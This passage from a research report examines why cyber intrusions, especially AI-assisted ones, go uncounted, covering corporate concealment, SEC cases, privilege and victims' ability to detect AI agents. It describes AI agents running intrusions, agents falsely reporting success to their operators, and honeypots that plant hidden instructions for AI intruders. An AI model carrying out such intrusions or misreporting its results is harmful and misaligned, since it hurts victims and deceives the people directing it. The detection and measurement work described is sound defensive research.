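In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing someone else's felony. The judge gave him three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*. Sullivan argued on appeal that the agreement had made the hackers' access authorized, so there was no felony to conceal. The appeals court held that a company can't authorize a break-in after it has happened. Sullivan also argued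 that he personally had no duty to inform the FTC, but the court didn't settle that point, because Uber accepted that it had such a duty and the jury must have found that Sullivan caused the company to breach it. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

Few concealments are this well documented, because prosecutors had to prove each element of the crime to a jury. But one case can't show how often companies misuse bounties. Legitimate bounty payments often come with confidentiality terms too, so an outsider who sees only the payment can't tell whether the recipient just reported a flaw or first used it to steal data.

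### Disclosures that say too little

A company can also disclose an incident in words that hide its importance. The main cases stem from an espionage campaign discovered in 2020. Attackers widely believed to be Russian intelligence officers had put malicious code into an update of Orion, a program made by the American company SolarWinds. The update potentially gave them access to the systems of thousands of SolarWinds customers.

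In October 2024 the SEC accused four technology companies of misleading investors about intrusions connected to that campaign. According to The D&O Diary's *SEC Charges Four Companies for Downplaying Cyber Incidents* (2024), Unisys described its cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions in which attackers had taken data. The SEC made a similar accusation against Check Point, whose general warnings stayed much the same after it learned of a breach, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*.

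The other two admitted that attackers had got in but allegedly left out important details. Avaya said that the attacker had accessed a "limited number" of emails, and Mimecast did not disclose the extent of the attack, according to PYMNTS's *SEC Alleges 4 Companies Downplayed Cybersecurity Incident in Public Disclosures*. An understated filing like this puts an intrusion on record but can make a severe one look small, which could mislead policymakers even if the total count were right.

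Unisys agreed to pay $4 million and Avaya $1 million to settle charges of misleading cyber disclosures, according to an SEC announcement reposted by Dissent (2024) in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*. The allegations never went before a judge or jury, and Sallah Astarita & Cox's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* notes that the companies neither admitted nor denied them. Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure* reports that two SEC commissioners dissented and argued that the missing details were immaterial.

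The SEC did worse in court when it sued SolarWinds and the company's security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the SEC accused SolarWinds and Brown of overstating the company's security before the attack and describing the attack incompletely afterward. SolarWinds had announced the attack in December 2020, while it was still investigating. In July 2024 the judge threw out most of the case, including the complaint about the announcement, which he said relied on hindsight. He let only the claims about an earlier security statement on the company's website go forward. The SEC dropped those in November 2025 and cannot bring them again. *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (SEC, 2025) says the decision was discretionary and doesn't necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases.

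Tannenbaum and colleagues expect the SEC to concentrate on serious misstatements that harm investors. If they are right, a company that describes an intrusion vaguely has less to fear from the SEC than in 2024. Private lawsuits are still a risk, and they may encourage vagueness. Plaintiffs' lawyers search a company's public statements for inconsistencies and omissions, so the company may later have to defend each extra detail it puts in a filing.

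### Bad news on a busy day

Companies that disclose a breach can still do so when few people will notice. *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* compared the timing of American breach announcements from 2008 to 2018 with how busy the news was in the *Wall Street Journal*. The study used only the predictable part of the news load, because companies can't plan around busy days they don't foresee. When the predictable load was one standard deviation above average, companies announced 4.44% more breaches. The effect was stronger for breaches that were severe, had causes inside the company, or exposed health data or login details.

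An increase of 4.44% means about 104 announcements on busy days for every 100 on ordinary ones, so most companies probably don't time their announcements this way, or can't. But the benefit seems large. The study estimated that the median company lost $347 million in market value if it announced a breach on an average news day, and $85 million on a day one standard deviation busier.

Companies can also release good news at the same time as they disclose a breach. Gay's *Strategic News Bundling and Privacy Breach Disclosures* examined breaches from 2005 to 2014 and found that share prices fell by an average of 0.27% when the news broke. Each positive report a company released that day above its usual number could raise the return by 0.47%, more than enough to cancel the fall. In IAPP's *Do data breaches hurt the bottom line?*, Gay gives the example of the health insurer Anthem, which announced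 in February 2015 that criminals had stolen data on 80 million customers and employees. Its shares barely fell that day and hit a record a few days later, helped by better earnings and forecasts.

Gay's results are stronger evidence that good news can mask bad news than that companies plan the timing. Earnings come out on a regular schedule, and a breach law may force a company to announce a breach in the same week. Neither form of timing removes an incident from official records, since the company still notifies whomever it has to. But lists compiled from news reports are more likely to miss a breach that journalists had no time to cover.

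### Investigations that leave no report

In an American lawsuit, each side can normally demand the other's documents. Exceptions cover confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice (attorney-client privilege) and material prepared because of expected litigation (work-product immunity). After an intrusion, a company therefore often has its lawyers hire the technical investigators, hoping that one of these exceptions will cover the findings.

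For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators, about what happens after an intrusion. They found that lawyers often tell investigators not to recommend security improvements, limit investigators' direct contact with the victim, and insist on hiring a firm that doesn't know the victim's network. Few of the victim's staff see the conclusions. Lawyers also frequently refuse to give written material to insurers, regulators or the police, because the victim could lose its legal protection by sharing it. Increasingly, they tell investigators not to write a final report, which leaves the company with less to hand over if a judge rejects its claim to confidentiality.

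The interviews are good evidence that these practices exist, because people on different sides of an investigation described them. The interviews can't show what share of investigations end without a report. The lawyers are doing their job, which is to protect the client in court. Schwarcz and colleagues propose to change the incentive by giving the material legal protection whether or not a lawyer is involved. In return, victims would have to disclose specific forensic evidence.

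Leaving no written account of how the attacker worked may distort a count of AI-assisted intrusions more than any other kind of concealment, and a victim can do this while meeting every legal deadline. If nobody suspected AI in the first weeks, a later investigator would have only the surviving logs to correct the record. Insurers' files may have the same gap, because an insurer that received no written findings can't tell whether an AI model was involved.

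### What security staff say in surveys

Security companies regularly publish surveys that suggest concealment is routine. In one of the best known, 48% of IT and security leaders told Keeper, which sells password managers, that they knew of an attack their organization had not reported to the proper outside authorities. Other surveys measure how many security staff have ever been told by an employer to keep quiet about a breach.

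The 48% is a share of people, not of attacks. If 100 organizations each had ten attacks and 48 of the organizations each failed to report one, 48 of the 1,000 attacks went unreported, or about 5%. At the other extreme, if those 48 organizations reported none of their attacks, the share would be 48%. "Attack" is also much broader than "intrusion", so a respondent might be thinking of a blocked attempt that no law required anyone to report.

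Keeper also has a commercial interest in companies worrying about breaches, and people who agree to take such surveys may differ from those who don't. The surveys could also understate concealment, since people who helped hide a breach have a reason to deny it. A short question about being told to keep quiet can easily fail to distinguish a normal instruction not to discuss an open investigation with journalists from a possibly illegal one not to tell the regulator. These surveys make it plausible that security staff face pressure to stay silent, but they don't provide a basis for estimating how many intrusions remain hidden.

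### Government agencies as victims

A government agency has no shareholders, so it has one less reason than a company to hide an intrusion. But its leaders can still lose their jobs or face an angry legislature, and the agency can often cite national security as a reason not to disclose. The UK Electoral Commission, which oversees elections and holds copies of the electoral registers, took ten months to tell the public about a breach.

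The ICO (2024), Britain's data protection regulator, found that attackers had access to the Electoral Commission's email server from August 2021 until October 2022. They impersonated a user and exploited flaws for which fixes had been available since the spring of 2021. The servers held the names and addresses of about 40 million people. The Commission discovered the attack in October 2022 and announced it in August 2023, two years after it began.

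Whether this was concealment depends on who needed to know. The Commission told the ICO within 72 hours of learning that attackers might have accessed data, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Electoral Commission falls victim to cyber-attack*. In a later statement, the Commission said that it removed the attacker and improved its security before telling the public. Public Sector Executive's *Cyber attack* quotes the Commission's chief executive as saying that it could not know for certain which files the attackers had opened, and that much of the register data was already public. European and British data law requires an organization to tell the people affected by a breach only if the risk to them is high, so the Commission may have had no duty to tell them sooner. When the ICO reprimanded the Commission in 2024, it criticized unpatched software and weak passwords but did not mention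 the delay. These reasons could easily explain a delay of several weeks, but they are less convincing for one of ten months.

The American federal courts have told the public much less about two breaches of their electronic filing system, which stores case files, including sealed documents. Wyden (2025), a letter to the chief justice from the Democratic senator Ron Wyden, sets out the history. The Department of Homeland Security found weaknesses in the system in December 2020, and the courts announced an "apparent compromise" on 6 January 2021. A mob stormed the Capitol that afternoon, so the announcement was likely to get little attention, though the timing may have been a coincidence. Jerrold Nadler, then chair of the House Judiciary Committee, later said that three hostile foreign actors had broken in.

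In July 2022, Wyden sent the courts' administrative office basic questions, such as when the hackers got in and what they accessed. The office refused to answer. In August 2025, Politico reported that hackers had broken into the system again, through security holes known for five years. The courts issued a statement the next day. Wyden wrote that they had still not notified people whose information the hackers stole in 2020, and asked for an independent public review of both breaches. The administrative office avoided answering the request in its reply and described plans for a new system, according to Court Watch's *Chief Justice Stonewalls Congress on PACER Hack, Senator Says* (2025).

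American law treats the courts differently from executive agencies. Wyden notes that the agencies and their inspectors general must report cybersecurity incidents to Congress and give substantive briefings on hacks. The courts don't follow that practice or the security standards that bind the agencies. Their refusal to answer is on record, but the reason is disputed. Wyden says he strongly suspects they are covering up negligence. Sealed files can name informants and reveal intelligence sources, so there are good reasons not to publish a list of what the hackers took. It's much harder to see why, five years later, the courts could not tell Congress in confidence when the attackers got in.

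The courts had to be more open in October 2026, when an attack disabled the service that the contractor BAE Systems runs to send out notices for every federal bankruptcy court. The outage began on 9 October, and the incident was public by the 15th, when United States Courts published *Cybersecurity Incident Disrupting Bankruptcy Court Operations* (2026). Creditors across the country had stopped receiving official notices, so the courts could hardly have kept the incident secret. Nobody had announced a cause a day later, when Otto (2026) covered the outage in *Cybersecurity incident at BAE Systems disrupts US bankruptcy court system*. At the end of the month, BAE Systems said that the attackers had extracted no data, as Greig (2026) reported in *Federal bankruptcy courts contractor says no data stolen during cyber intrusion*. No hackers had claimed responsibility by then. Victims of an outage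 have to admit that something happened, but they don't have to explain how, and outsiders would need that explanation to judge whether AI was involved.

### Agencies as keepers of other people's reports

Agencies also keep secrets for the organizations that report to them. They often have to, because victims report more willingly when they expect confidentiality. But a regulator can also withhold details that seem harmless. In September 2023, a month after the Electoral Commission's announcement, someone asked the ICO when it had first heard of the attack. In *IC-250898-W7D3* (2023), the ICO withheld the date, which would have let an outsider begin to check the Commission's claim that it had reported within 72 hours. The ICO may have refused because it was still investigating the breach, and regulators often withhold information about open cases. British authorities later refused to give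 Ali and Hicks even the types of attack in some reports, as the section on notification laws described.

The Cyber Safety Review Board in the US Department of Homeland Security could have published more about incidents. President Trump dismissed all its members on the second day of his current term, and Wyden wrote in August 2025 that Trump had appointed no new ones. Such boards can publish an account that is independent of the victim's lawyers and of the agency that received the report, though they don't stop victims from hiding an intrusion.

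Confidential reports distort the count of incidents less than unreported intrusions do, because the agency still has the file and can publish totals or let researchers see it later. But confidentiality makes the agency's performance hard to check. If a regulator received a report of an AI-assisted intrusion and did nothing with it, only the regulator and the victim would know.

### Good reasons to stay quiet

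Early accounts of an intrusion are often wrong. A company may alarm customers who were never at risk if it announces too much, or be accused of hiding the rest if it announces too little. SolarWinds faced that accusation, and the judge agreed that a court should consider that the company was still investigating when it made its first statement. Investigators were scarce in October 2026, so many victims probably remained uncertain for longer than usual.

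Police sometimes ask a victim to say nothing while they track the attacker, but such requests don't seem to explain why listed companies stay silent. Amir and colleagues looked for these requests in their 47 withheld cases and found none. A company might not reveal a request, but if it were accused of hiding an attack, it would have a strong reason to do so.

An announcement can also help attackers, who may destroy evidence or secure their access once they know they have been discovered, and it can attract others if the weakness is still unfixed. In 2011, when hackers breached 77 million PlayStation accounts, Sony said it had briefly delayed its announcement to fix vulnerabilities. AI probably increases this risk, since attackers can use models to turn a published weakness into a working attack more quickly. Attempts to exploit the PHP flaws of October 2026 multiplied soon after the flaws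 were announced. But a victim can usually admit to an intrusion without describing the flaw, and once it has fixed the flaw, it no longer has this reason to wait.

All of these explanations become weaker the longer the victim stays quiet. When Amir and colleagues counted only companies that had kept quiet for at least 14 days, the average fall in share price over the following month was 4.83% instead of 3.56%, so brief, innocent delays don't seem to explain their result. It also matters whether the victim told an authority in confidence. The Electoral Commission did so within days, while Uber made false statements to the FTC, which none of the good reasons for keeping an intrusion from the public would justify.

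### Whether AI is a reason to hide or an excuse

An attacker that sounds formidable can make a victim look less careless. When the British government blamed a Chinese state-affiliated group for the Electoral Commission breach, the Commission's chair said this demonstrated the international threats facing British democracy. The ICO later concluded that basic steps, such as installing updates, would very probably have prevented the breach. Both statements can be true, but the chair's is much more comfortable for the victim. Blaming AI could serve the same purpose, and some victims may do so on thin evidence. A count of AI-assisted intrusions based on victims' statements would then include some in which AI played no part.

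Other victims would rather not mention AI. The September 2026 campaign cost the hacker very little per victim, and a company may not want customers to know that such a cheap attack succeeded against it. If attackers got in by hijacking the victim's own AI agent, mentioning AI means admitting that the victim gave the agent too much access. Lawyers are also likely to object. Tannenbaum and colleagues advise companies to tie their public statements to verified technical facts, and a company whose investigators wrote no report would struggle to verify that a model carried out the intrusion.

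No study has yet tested which motive is stronger. Researchers could compare what the same victims tell the public with what they tell their insurers. If victims mention AI more often in public, they are probably using it as an excuse, but if they mention it more often to their insurers, they are probably embarrassed by it.

AI's involvement probably has less effect on the decision to hide the intrusion itself, because lawsuits and lost customers follow either way. It could still make hiding the intrusion riskier for some victims. When attackers use a commercial model, its developer may have a record of the attack and may publish it, as Anthropic did in November 2025. Victims can't know whether the developer will name them. If the attackers ran an open-weight model on their own machines, victims can expect to keep the intrusion secret about as easily as one carried out without AI.

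## Whether a victim can tell that AI was used

Victims can sometimes tell that an AI agent attacked them, mostly when the agent worked very fast or the attacker left files in the open. They can rarely tell when a human intruder used AI to prepare. Nobody seems to have measured how often victims recognize AI use, so a count that relies on their reports could be far too low.

### What a victim's records contain

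An organization's logs record logins, commands, file transfers and network connections. They show what an attacker did and when, but not whether each step came from a person, an ordinary script or an AI model. A login with a stolen password looks the same in all three cases.

Attackers get much of their help from AI before they reach the victim. Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), found that 560 of them (67.3%) had used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move from system to system inside a network (lateral movement). These figures count accounts, not intrusions, but they suggest that the most common kind of help leaves the victim with malware and no record of what wrote it. An investigator may suspect from the style of the code that a model wrote it, but attackers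 copy each other's tools, so model-written malware can turn up in an attack by someone who never used AI.

An agent that carries out the intrusion itself leaves more evidence, but all of it is ambiguous.

| Evidence | Why it suggests AI | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that follow each other within seconds | An agent doesn't stop to read, type or sleep | Ordinary scripts are just as fast |
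| Bursts of varied activity | An agent can try many approaches at once | Scanning software, a team of people, or a security test that nobody told the staff about |
| Characteristic wording or odd mistakes | Models have habits of style | People have habits too, and can paste in text from a chatbot |
| Prompts, session logs or tool names left behind | They come directly from the attacker's software | A person may have done most of the work, and names in the files can be false |

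Investigators can combine these clues if the logs still exist. Egan and Nie cite an average of eight months for organizations to identify and contain a data breach, so a company that deletes its logs sooner may have nothing left to examine.

### Why speed is weak evidence

The attacks of late 2026 often involved AI attack frameworks, which connect a model to hacking tools and let it choose the next step. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a CISA alert dated 30 November, advised organizations to watch for high-volume bursts of activity and disabled security tools. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reported that Canadian officials had described incidents in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target. A victim can't normally see when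 an attacker chose it, so those officials probably either had the attackers' own records or measured the time from first contact.

Security companies also treat speed as a sign of AI. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) found that in 2025 the fastest attackers stole data four times as quickly as before. Digitalisation World's *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), citing more than 750 incidents, reports that the time fell from five hours to about 72 minutes and describes this as a sign that AI may be contributing. But Palo Alto Networks also reports that weaknesses in logins and accounts played a material part in almost 90% of investigations, and that attackers increasingly log in with stolen credentials. Attackers who start with a working password can skip the slow part of a break-in whether or not they use AI.

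Most fast intrusions may be carried out without AI, even if AI-run intrusions are usually faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI agents carry out 100 of 1,000 intrusions, and that half of those end in data theft within an hour, compared with a tenth of the rest. Then 50 AI-run intrusions and 90 others would be that fast, and an investigator who blamed AI for all 140 would be wrong about nearly two-thirds of them.

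A speed test would also miss slower agents. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed a near-autonomous attack in July 2026. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, over about four days the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, compromised 85 accounts and took more than 2,564 personnel records. The case shows that a victim can recognize an AI-run attack and admit to it, though a national government has far better investigators than most victims.

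Noise may also become a less useful clue. Zorz writes in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that the frameworks trade stealth for speed "for now". If later tools are quieter, the recognition rate could fall even as investigators improve.

Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Zorz's article that skilled human attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so everyone else saw mostly uniform automated scanning. He says attackers can now afford to have agents study an obscure company's custom software and forgotten web pages. If Roth is right, close attention to an unimportant target is becoming another sign of AI, though a small supplier may also attract a human attacker who wants to reach its customers.

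### What incident-response firms count

Incident-response firms see many victims, so they could publish the share of their cases that involved AI, but the headline findings of their 2026 reports mostly describe how AI has changed attacks in general. Cynet's *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations* draws on 304 incidents from January to June and concludes that AI let attackers work faster, at higher volume and with less manual work. Sophos' *AI Security 2026*, which also uses casework, found that AI was speeding up familiar operations, with limited evidence of entirely new types of attack.

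*AI, Automation and Attacks*, by Palo Alto Networks' research and response team, Unit 42, lists the uses of AI that the team's investigations illustrate, which are faster software development, automated writing and easier reconnaissance. Most of this happens on the attacker's side, as it did with the accounts Anthropic banned. An investigator with only the victim's logs would have trouble proving any of it.

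To measure the share of intrusions that used AI, investigators would need to apply the same stated test to every case, including those where nobody suspected AI. They should also separate cases where they looked and found no sign of AI from those where the logs were too poor to tell. If a firm found AI use in 60 of 300 cases but could not judge 150 others, the share would be 20% of all cases and 40% of those it could judge. Both figures would be correct, so readers would need to know which one they were given.

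Government agencies have been just as vague. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, writes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organizations in several sectors were reporting incidents that involved the frameworks. CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organizations, but it did not explain in the alert how it knew the frameworks were involved. A spokesperson also declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies the attacks had affected.

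These statements are good evidence that some victims or responders can recognize the use of AI. In February, Egan and Nie thought the US government could not do this systematically. The statements don't show whether the victims or the responders recognized it. CISA responded to the incidents, so its staff may have found signs that the victims had missed.

### Decoys that test the attacker

Researchers can get better evidence from honeypots, which are decoy systems. Because a honeypot has no real users, researchers can design it to provoke behavior that reveals whether the attacker is a human or an AI.

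Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, put deliberately vulnerable servers on the internet, hid instructions to AI models in the text an intruder would see, and timed the responses. An ordinary script would not understand the instructions, and a person who followed them would probably take longer than a model, so an intruder that follows them quickly is probably an AI agent. But developers now train models to resist hidden instructions, so a honeypot of this kind will miss more agents over time and may show a decline in AI intrusions that has not happened.

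*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes decoys that work without hidden instructions. They offer bait such as fake credentials, but first request the model's name and a written justification, as a well-run company's system might. If the agent gives a plausible model name, the software uses it. Otherwise, the software tries to identify the model by splitting the justification into runs of two to five characters, giving more weight to the distinctive ones, and comparing the result with stored samples from known models.

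This method picked the right model out of 15 in at least 90% of runs. In 92% of runs, a separate test identified which of four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) the agent was using. When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still helped to identify them.

Every attacker in the experiment was an AI agent, and the researchers tested only whether they could tell which AI it was, so the 90% doesn't show how often a victim could recognize that AI was used. Their writing test always picks the closest known model, so it would name a model even for text written by a person. Ordinary victims also lack the experiment's decoys. An earlier system that Pasquini and colleagues review is closer to a victim's position because it uses only the commands an agent runs on a honeypot. It named the right model family in 98% of sessions, but it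 had only seven models to choose from and was tested in a single scenario.

The experiment also showed that model names in an attacker's traffic are unreliable. Agents gave at least one model name in 95% of runs and included the correct one in 89%. But only 49% of all the names they gave were correct, and the rest were mostly placeholders or retired models. On one decoy, 13 of the 15 models at some point called themselves Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old Anthropic model, possibly because its name is common in training data. A victim that found that name in its logs could easily blame the wrong developer, and a count of intrusions by type of model would then overstate the role of the best-known models.

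Honeypots could still provide a useful trend, because they don't depend on victims noticing or reporting anything. If researchers ran the same decoys for several years and regularly tested them with known AI agents and human attackers, they could estimate how the share of AI-run attempts was changing. The result would apply mainly to attackers who search the internet for any weak system, since someone who wants a particular company's designs has no reason to visit a decoy. Some attack agents also already recognize honeypots and can avoid them.

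### What the developer sees and the victim doesn't

The developer of a commercial model can read users' requests, so Anthropic could count the users it banned and rate how dangerous they were, which no victim could have done. *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* reports that the share of banned accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study year to 56% in the second.

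Resellers make it harder for a developer to tell who is using its model. Martin reports that the British agency attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to the combination of the frameworks, cheap and capable open models, and illegal resellers of access to commercial models. When an attacker buys access through a reseller, the developer still receives the requests, but the account belongs to someone else and may carry many customers' traffic, so the developer might count ten attackers as one.

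When attackers run an open-weight model themselves, the evidence has to come from the victim's logs or the attacker's mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues recount a campaign in which Unit 42 investigators identified a DeepSeek model and the agent software around it because the attacker had accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. Even a victim with unusual expertise may learn only part of what happened. In July 2026, Hugging Face could see that an AI agent had attacked it but did not name the source.

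### The ARTEX scan

Outsiders can also look for the attackers' software. ARTEX is an AI attack framework that a developer released in July 2026 as a free tool for authorized security testing. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465 servers with an ARTEX control console open to the public (Poireault, 2026, *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*). About 650 of these servers were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which leaves roughly 815 deployments that look distinct.

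When Censys published the results on 5 November, security companies and governments had publicly linked ARTEX to only a few campaigns. CrowdStrike had connected it to attacks on South Korean financial institutions, and Microsoft to a large compromise of customers of ConnectWise, which makes IT management software. India's national response team had warned of a group that used ARTEX and other AI tools against financial and cryptocurrency companies.

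The gap suggests that the public record misses a lot of activity, but it can't show how much, because the number of consoles may differ widely from the number of intrusions. Some of the 815 consoles probably belong to security testers, researchers or curious people who never attacked anyone. One console can also serve many attacks, as the September 2026 campaign against about 100 companies shows for AI agents in general. A scan also misses consoles hidden from the internet, and careful attackers are more likely to hide theirs.

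Censys found other suspicious software on 155 of the servers, or 10.6%. Even this count may include legitimate testers, because Censys's list of threats includes a scanning tool by the creator of ARTEX and other frameworks that such testers use. The 32 servers with publicly readable folders of tools for different stages of an attack are better evidence of criminal use. Another 43 servers ran software for managing or reselling access to AI models, which fits the British agency's concern about resellers.

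Censys sells scanning, so it has a commercial interest in these results. *ARTEX and AI Attack Tools* (Lake, 2026), a post on the company's blog, uses ARTEX to argue that security teams need first-hand scan data. This is a reason to be careful with the interpretation, but there is little reason to doubt the count, since other companies can scan for the same consoles.

The consoles record what the agents did, so their contents could help measure how often victims recognize that AI was used. But Poireault reports that researchers at the security company Check Point studied ARTEX control panels and found that agents ran large attacks with little human input but still failed and sometimes claimed successes that had not happened. Police who seize a console would therefore have to check each claimed intrusion against the victim's records before counting it.

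### What the forms ask

A victim that recognizes the use of AI needs somewhere to report it. CISA's revised form of 9 November 2026 sorts incidents into broad types, such as malware and insider threats, and has victims use MITRE ATT&CK terms to describe what they saw the attacker do. Neither Pogorelec (2026), in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*, nor Mascellino mentions a question about AI.

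The questions about techniques can't show whether an attacker used AI. CISA says that the frameworks "do not change" attackers' tactics and techniques or the weaknesses they target. A victim could therefore answer every question correctly and still describe an AI agent and a human attacker in the same words. The two differ mainly in speed and scale, so exact times for the first access, each later step and the theft would be more useful to an analyst than a longer list of techniques.

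Victims can still mention AI in a free-text answer or an email, but these mentions are hard to count. CISA's alert calls the frameworks' agents "super intelligence (SI) agents", while most companies would write "AI", "LLM" or the name of a tool. A victim that doesn't mention AI may have looked for it and found nothing, not looked, or not thought it relevant. A question about whether AI was used, with the answers "yes", "no" and "not known", followed by one about the evidence, would separate these cases.

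CISA estimates that a response takes 30 minutes to prepare, including the time to gather information, which is far too short to establish whether a model was involved. Organizations that sign in can follow up with the agency after they submit a report, according to Pogorelec, so a victim could add that finding later, but most are not obliged to. British records can contain even less detail. Ali and Hicks found that England's health department did not hold information on how ransomware attackers had got in.

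The revised form could indirectly improve recognition of AI use, because CISA wants consistent descriptions so that it can link attacks on different organizations. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 victims of one campaign report it and each has an independent 10% chance of recognizing that AI was used. On average only two would recognize it, but the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If CISA linked the reports, it could reexamine all 20. But if one victim wrongly reported AI use, that mistake could also spread to the linked reports.

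### Correcting a count for recognition errors

Victims fail to recognize AI in some intrusions and wrongly blame it for others. If researchers knew how common each error was, they could correct the count of AI-assisted intrusions with a method that epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests.

Let p be the true share of reported intrusions that were AI-assisted, r the share of those that victims recognize, and w the share of the other reports that victims wrongly flag as AI-assisted. The share of reports with an AI flag, f, is then

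f = p × r + (1 − p) × w

Solving for p gives

p = (f − w) / (r − w)

Suppose, for illustration, that victims flag 12% of all reported intrusions as AI-assisted, correctly flagging 40% of those that involved AI and wrongly flagging 2% of those that didn't. The true share of AI-assisted intrusions is then (0.12 − 0.02) / (0.40 − 0.02), or about 26%. In 1,000 reports, about 263 intrusions would be AI-assisted. Victims would correctly flag about 105 of them and wrongly flag about 15 of the other 737, for a total of 120.

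If recognition then rose to 80% and nothing else changed, victims would flag about 22.5% of reports. The published share would nearly double without any additional attacks. If AI-assisted intrusions doubled instead and recognition stayed at 40%, the figure would be almost the same, so nobody could tell from the flags alone which change had occurred.

The corrected share depends heavily on the error rates. In this table, which also uses invented figures, victims flag 12% of reports in every row.

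| True cases recognized | Other cases wrongly flagged | True share of AI-assisted intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2% | 36% |
| 40% | 2% | 26% |
| 60% | 2% | 17% |
| 40% | 5% | 20% |
| 40% | 10% | 7% |

Most reports in these examples concern ordinary intrusions, so even a small error rate produces many wrong flags. After the publicity of October 2026, w may rise because victims are quicker to suspect AI or because some prefer to blame it.

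A single recognition rate also averages over cases that differ widely. If victims recognize AI use in 60% of agent-run intrusions but only 5% of those where AI just helped with preparation, an equal mix gives an overall rate of about 33%. If agents then carry out three quarters of AI-assisted intrusions, the rate rises to about 46%, even though investigators are no better at detecting AI use. Researchers would need to correct the counts for each group separately. The formula also doesn't account for intrusions that victims never report.

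### What would settle how often victims can tell

To measure how often victims recognize AI use, researchers need intrusions where another source shows whether AI was used. AI developers' records and consoles seized by police could provide some. For each intrusion, researchers would find out what the victim or its investigators had concluded before learning of this evidence. The September 2026 campaign would be a good start, because AI agents carried out all of its intrusions. The share of victims that had recognized this before the news broke would directly estimate the recognition rate, though only for one noisy campaign.

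Real cases like these can't show how often victims wrongly blame AI, because that would require intrusions known not to have involved AI. An experiment could measure both how often investigators make this mistake and how often they miss AI that was used. Companies already pay security testers to break into their networks. Some tests could use AI agents, others people with ordinary software, and others people with AI-written tools. Investigators would then receive only the logs that a normal victim would have, without knowing which kind of test produced them.

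Researchers would need around 90 AI-assisted tests to estimate a recognition rate of about 40% to within 10 percentage points, and around 190 tests without AI to estimate a wrong-flag rate of about 2% to within 2 points. They would have to repeat the experiment as the tools changed. They would also have to include companies with poor logs, because a result from large banks would not apply to a small manufacturer.

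## Whether AI developers report intrusions involving their models

AI developers have disclosed some intrusions that involved their models, nearly always voluntarily and on their own schedule. Outsiders can't tell how many more the developers know about. Developers have more to gain from exposing a user who misused a model than from admitting that their own agents broke into another organization during a test or internal work.

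### A misuse case that Anthropic disclosed

The best-known disclosure of misuse is Anthropic's report of 13 November 2025 on the Chinese campaign that Egan and Nie cite. Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent, in mid-September and investigated for about ten days. It concluded that the attackers were state-sponsored and had targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a small number of these organizations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six decision points per campaign.

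Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It could also describe activity the victims would have struggled to see. For example, the model sometimes gave its operators false reports that it had obtained working login details.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic named no victims, so nobody could compare its account with breach notices or company filings. It also left out technical details, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other organizations could have looked for in their own logs. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected its figure for the attack's speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. The original figure was too high by a factor of hundreds or more, and only Anthropic had the records needed to find the error.

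### What the developers' threat reports count

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish reports on misuse, but the figures can't be added together because each company counts something different.

| Developer and report | What it counts | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, study of accounts banned from March 2025 to March 2026 | 832 accounts | How many organizations the users broke into |
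| OpenAI, threat report of October 2025 | More than 40 networks disrupted since February 2024 | How many were hackers rather than scammers or propagandists |
| Google, threat report of November 2025 | No overall total; it describes types of malware and groups of attackers | How many accounts Google disabled and how many victims there were |

If one group opened 20 accounts and broke into five companies, Anthropic's method would add 20 to its total, OpenAI's would add one, and a count of intrusions would add five. Anthropic has sometimes counted victims too, as in August 2025, when it reported that one extortionist had used Claude Code against at least 17 organizations.

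None of the three companies said how many victims it had warned. OpenAI said it shares what it learns with partners where appropriate, but those partners may or may not include the organization under attack. Google is unusually well placed to report more because it owns the incident-response firm Mandiant. Google's analysts can see both attackers' requests to its Gemini models and the damage at Mandiant's clients, so they could work out how often misuse of Gemini led to an intrusion.

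These reports also include only the misuse that the developer detected. A developer may have little to report either because few attackers use its models or because it catches few of them.

### How OpenAI's agents came to light at Hugging Face

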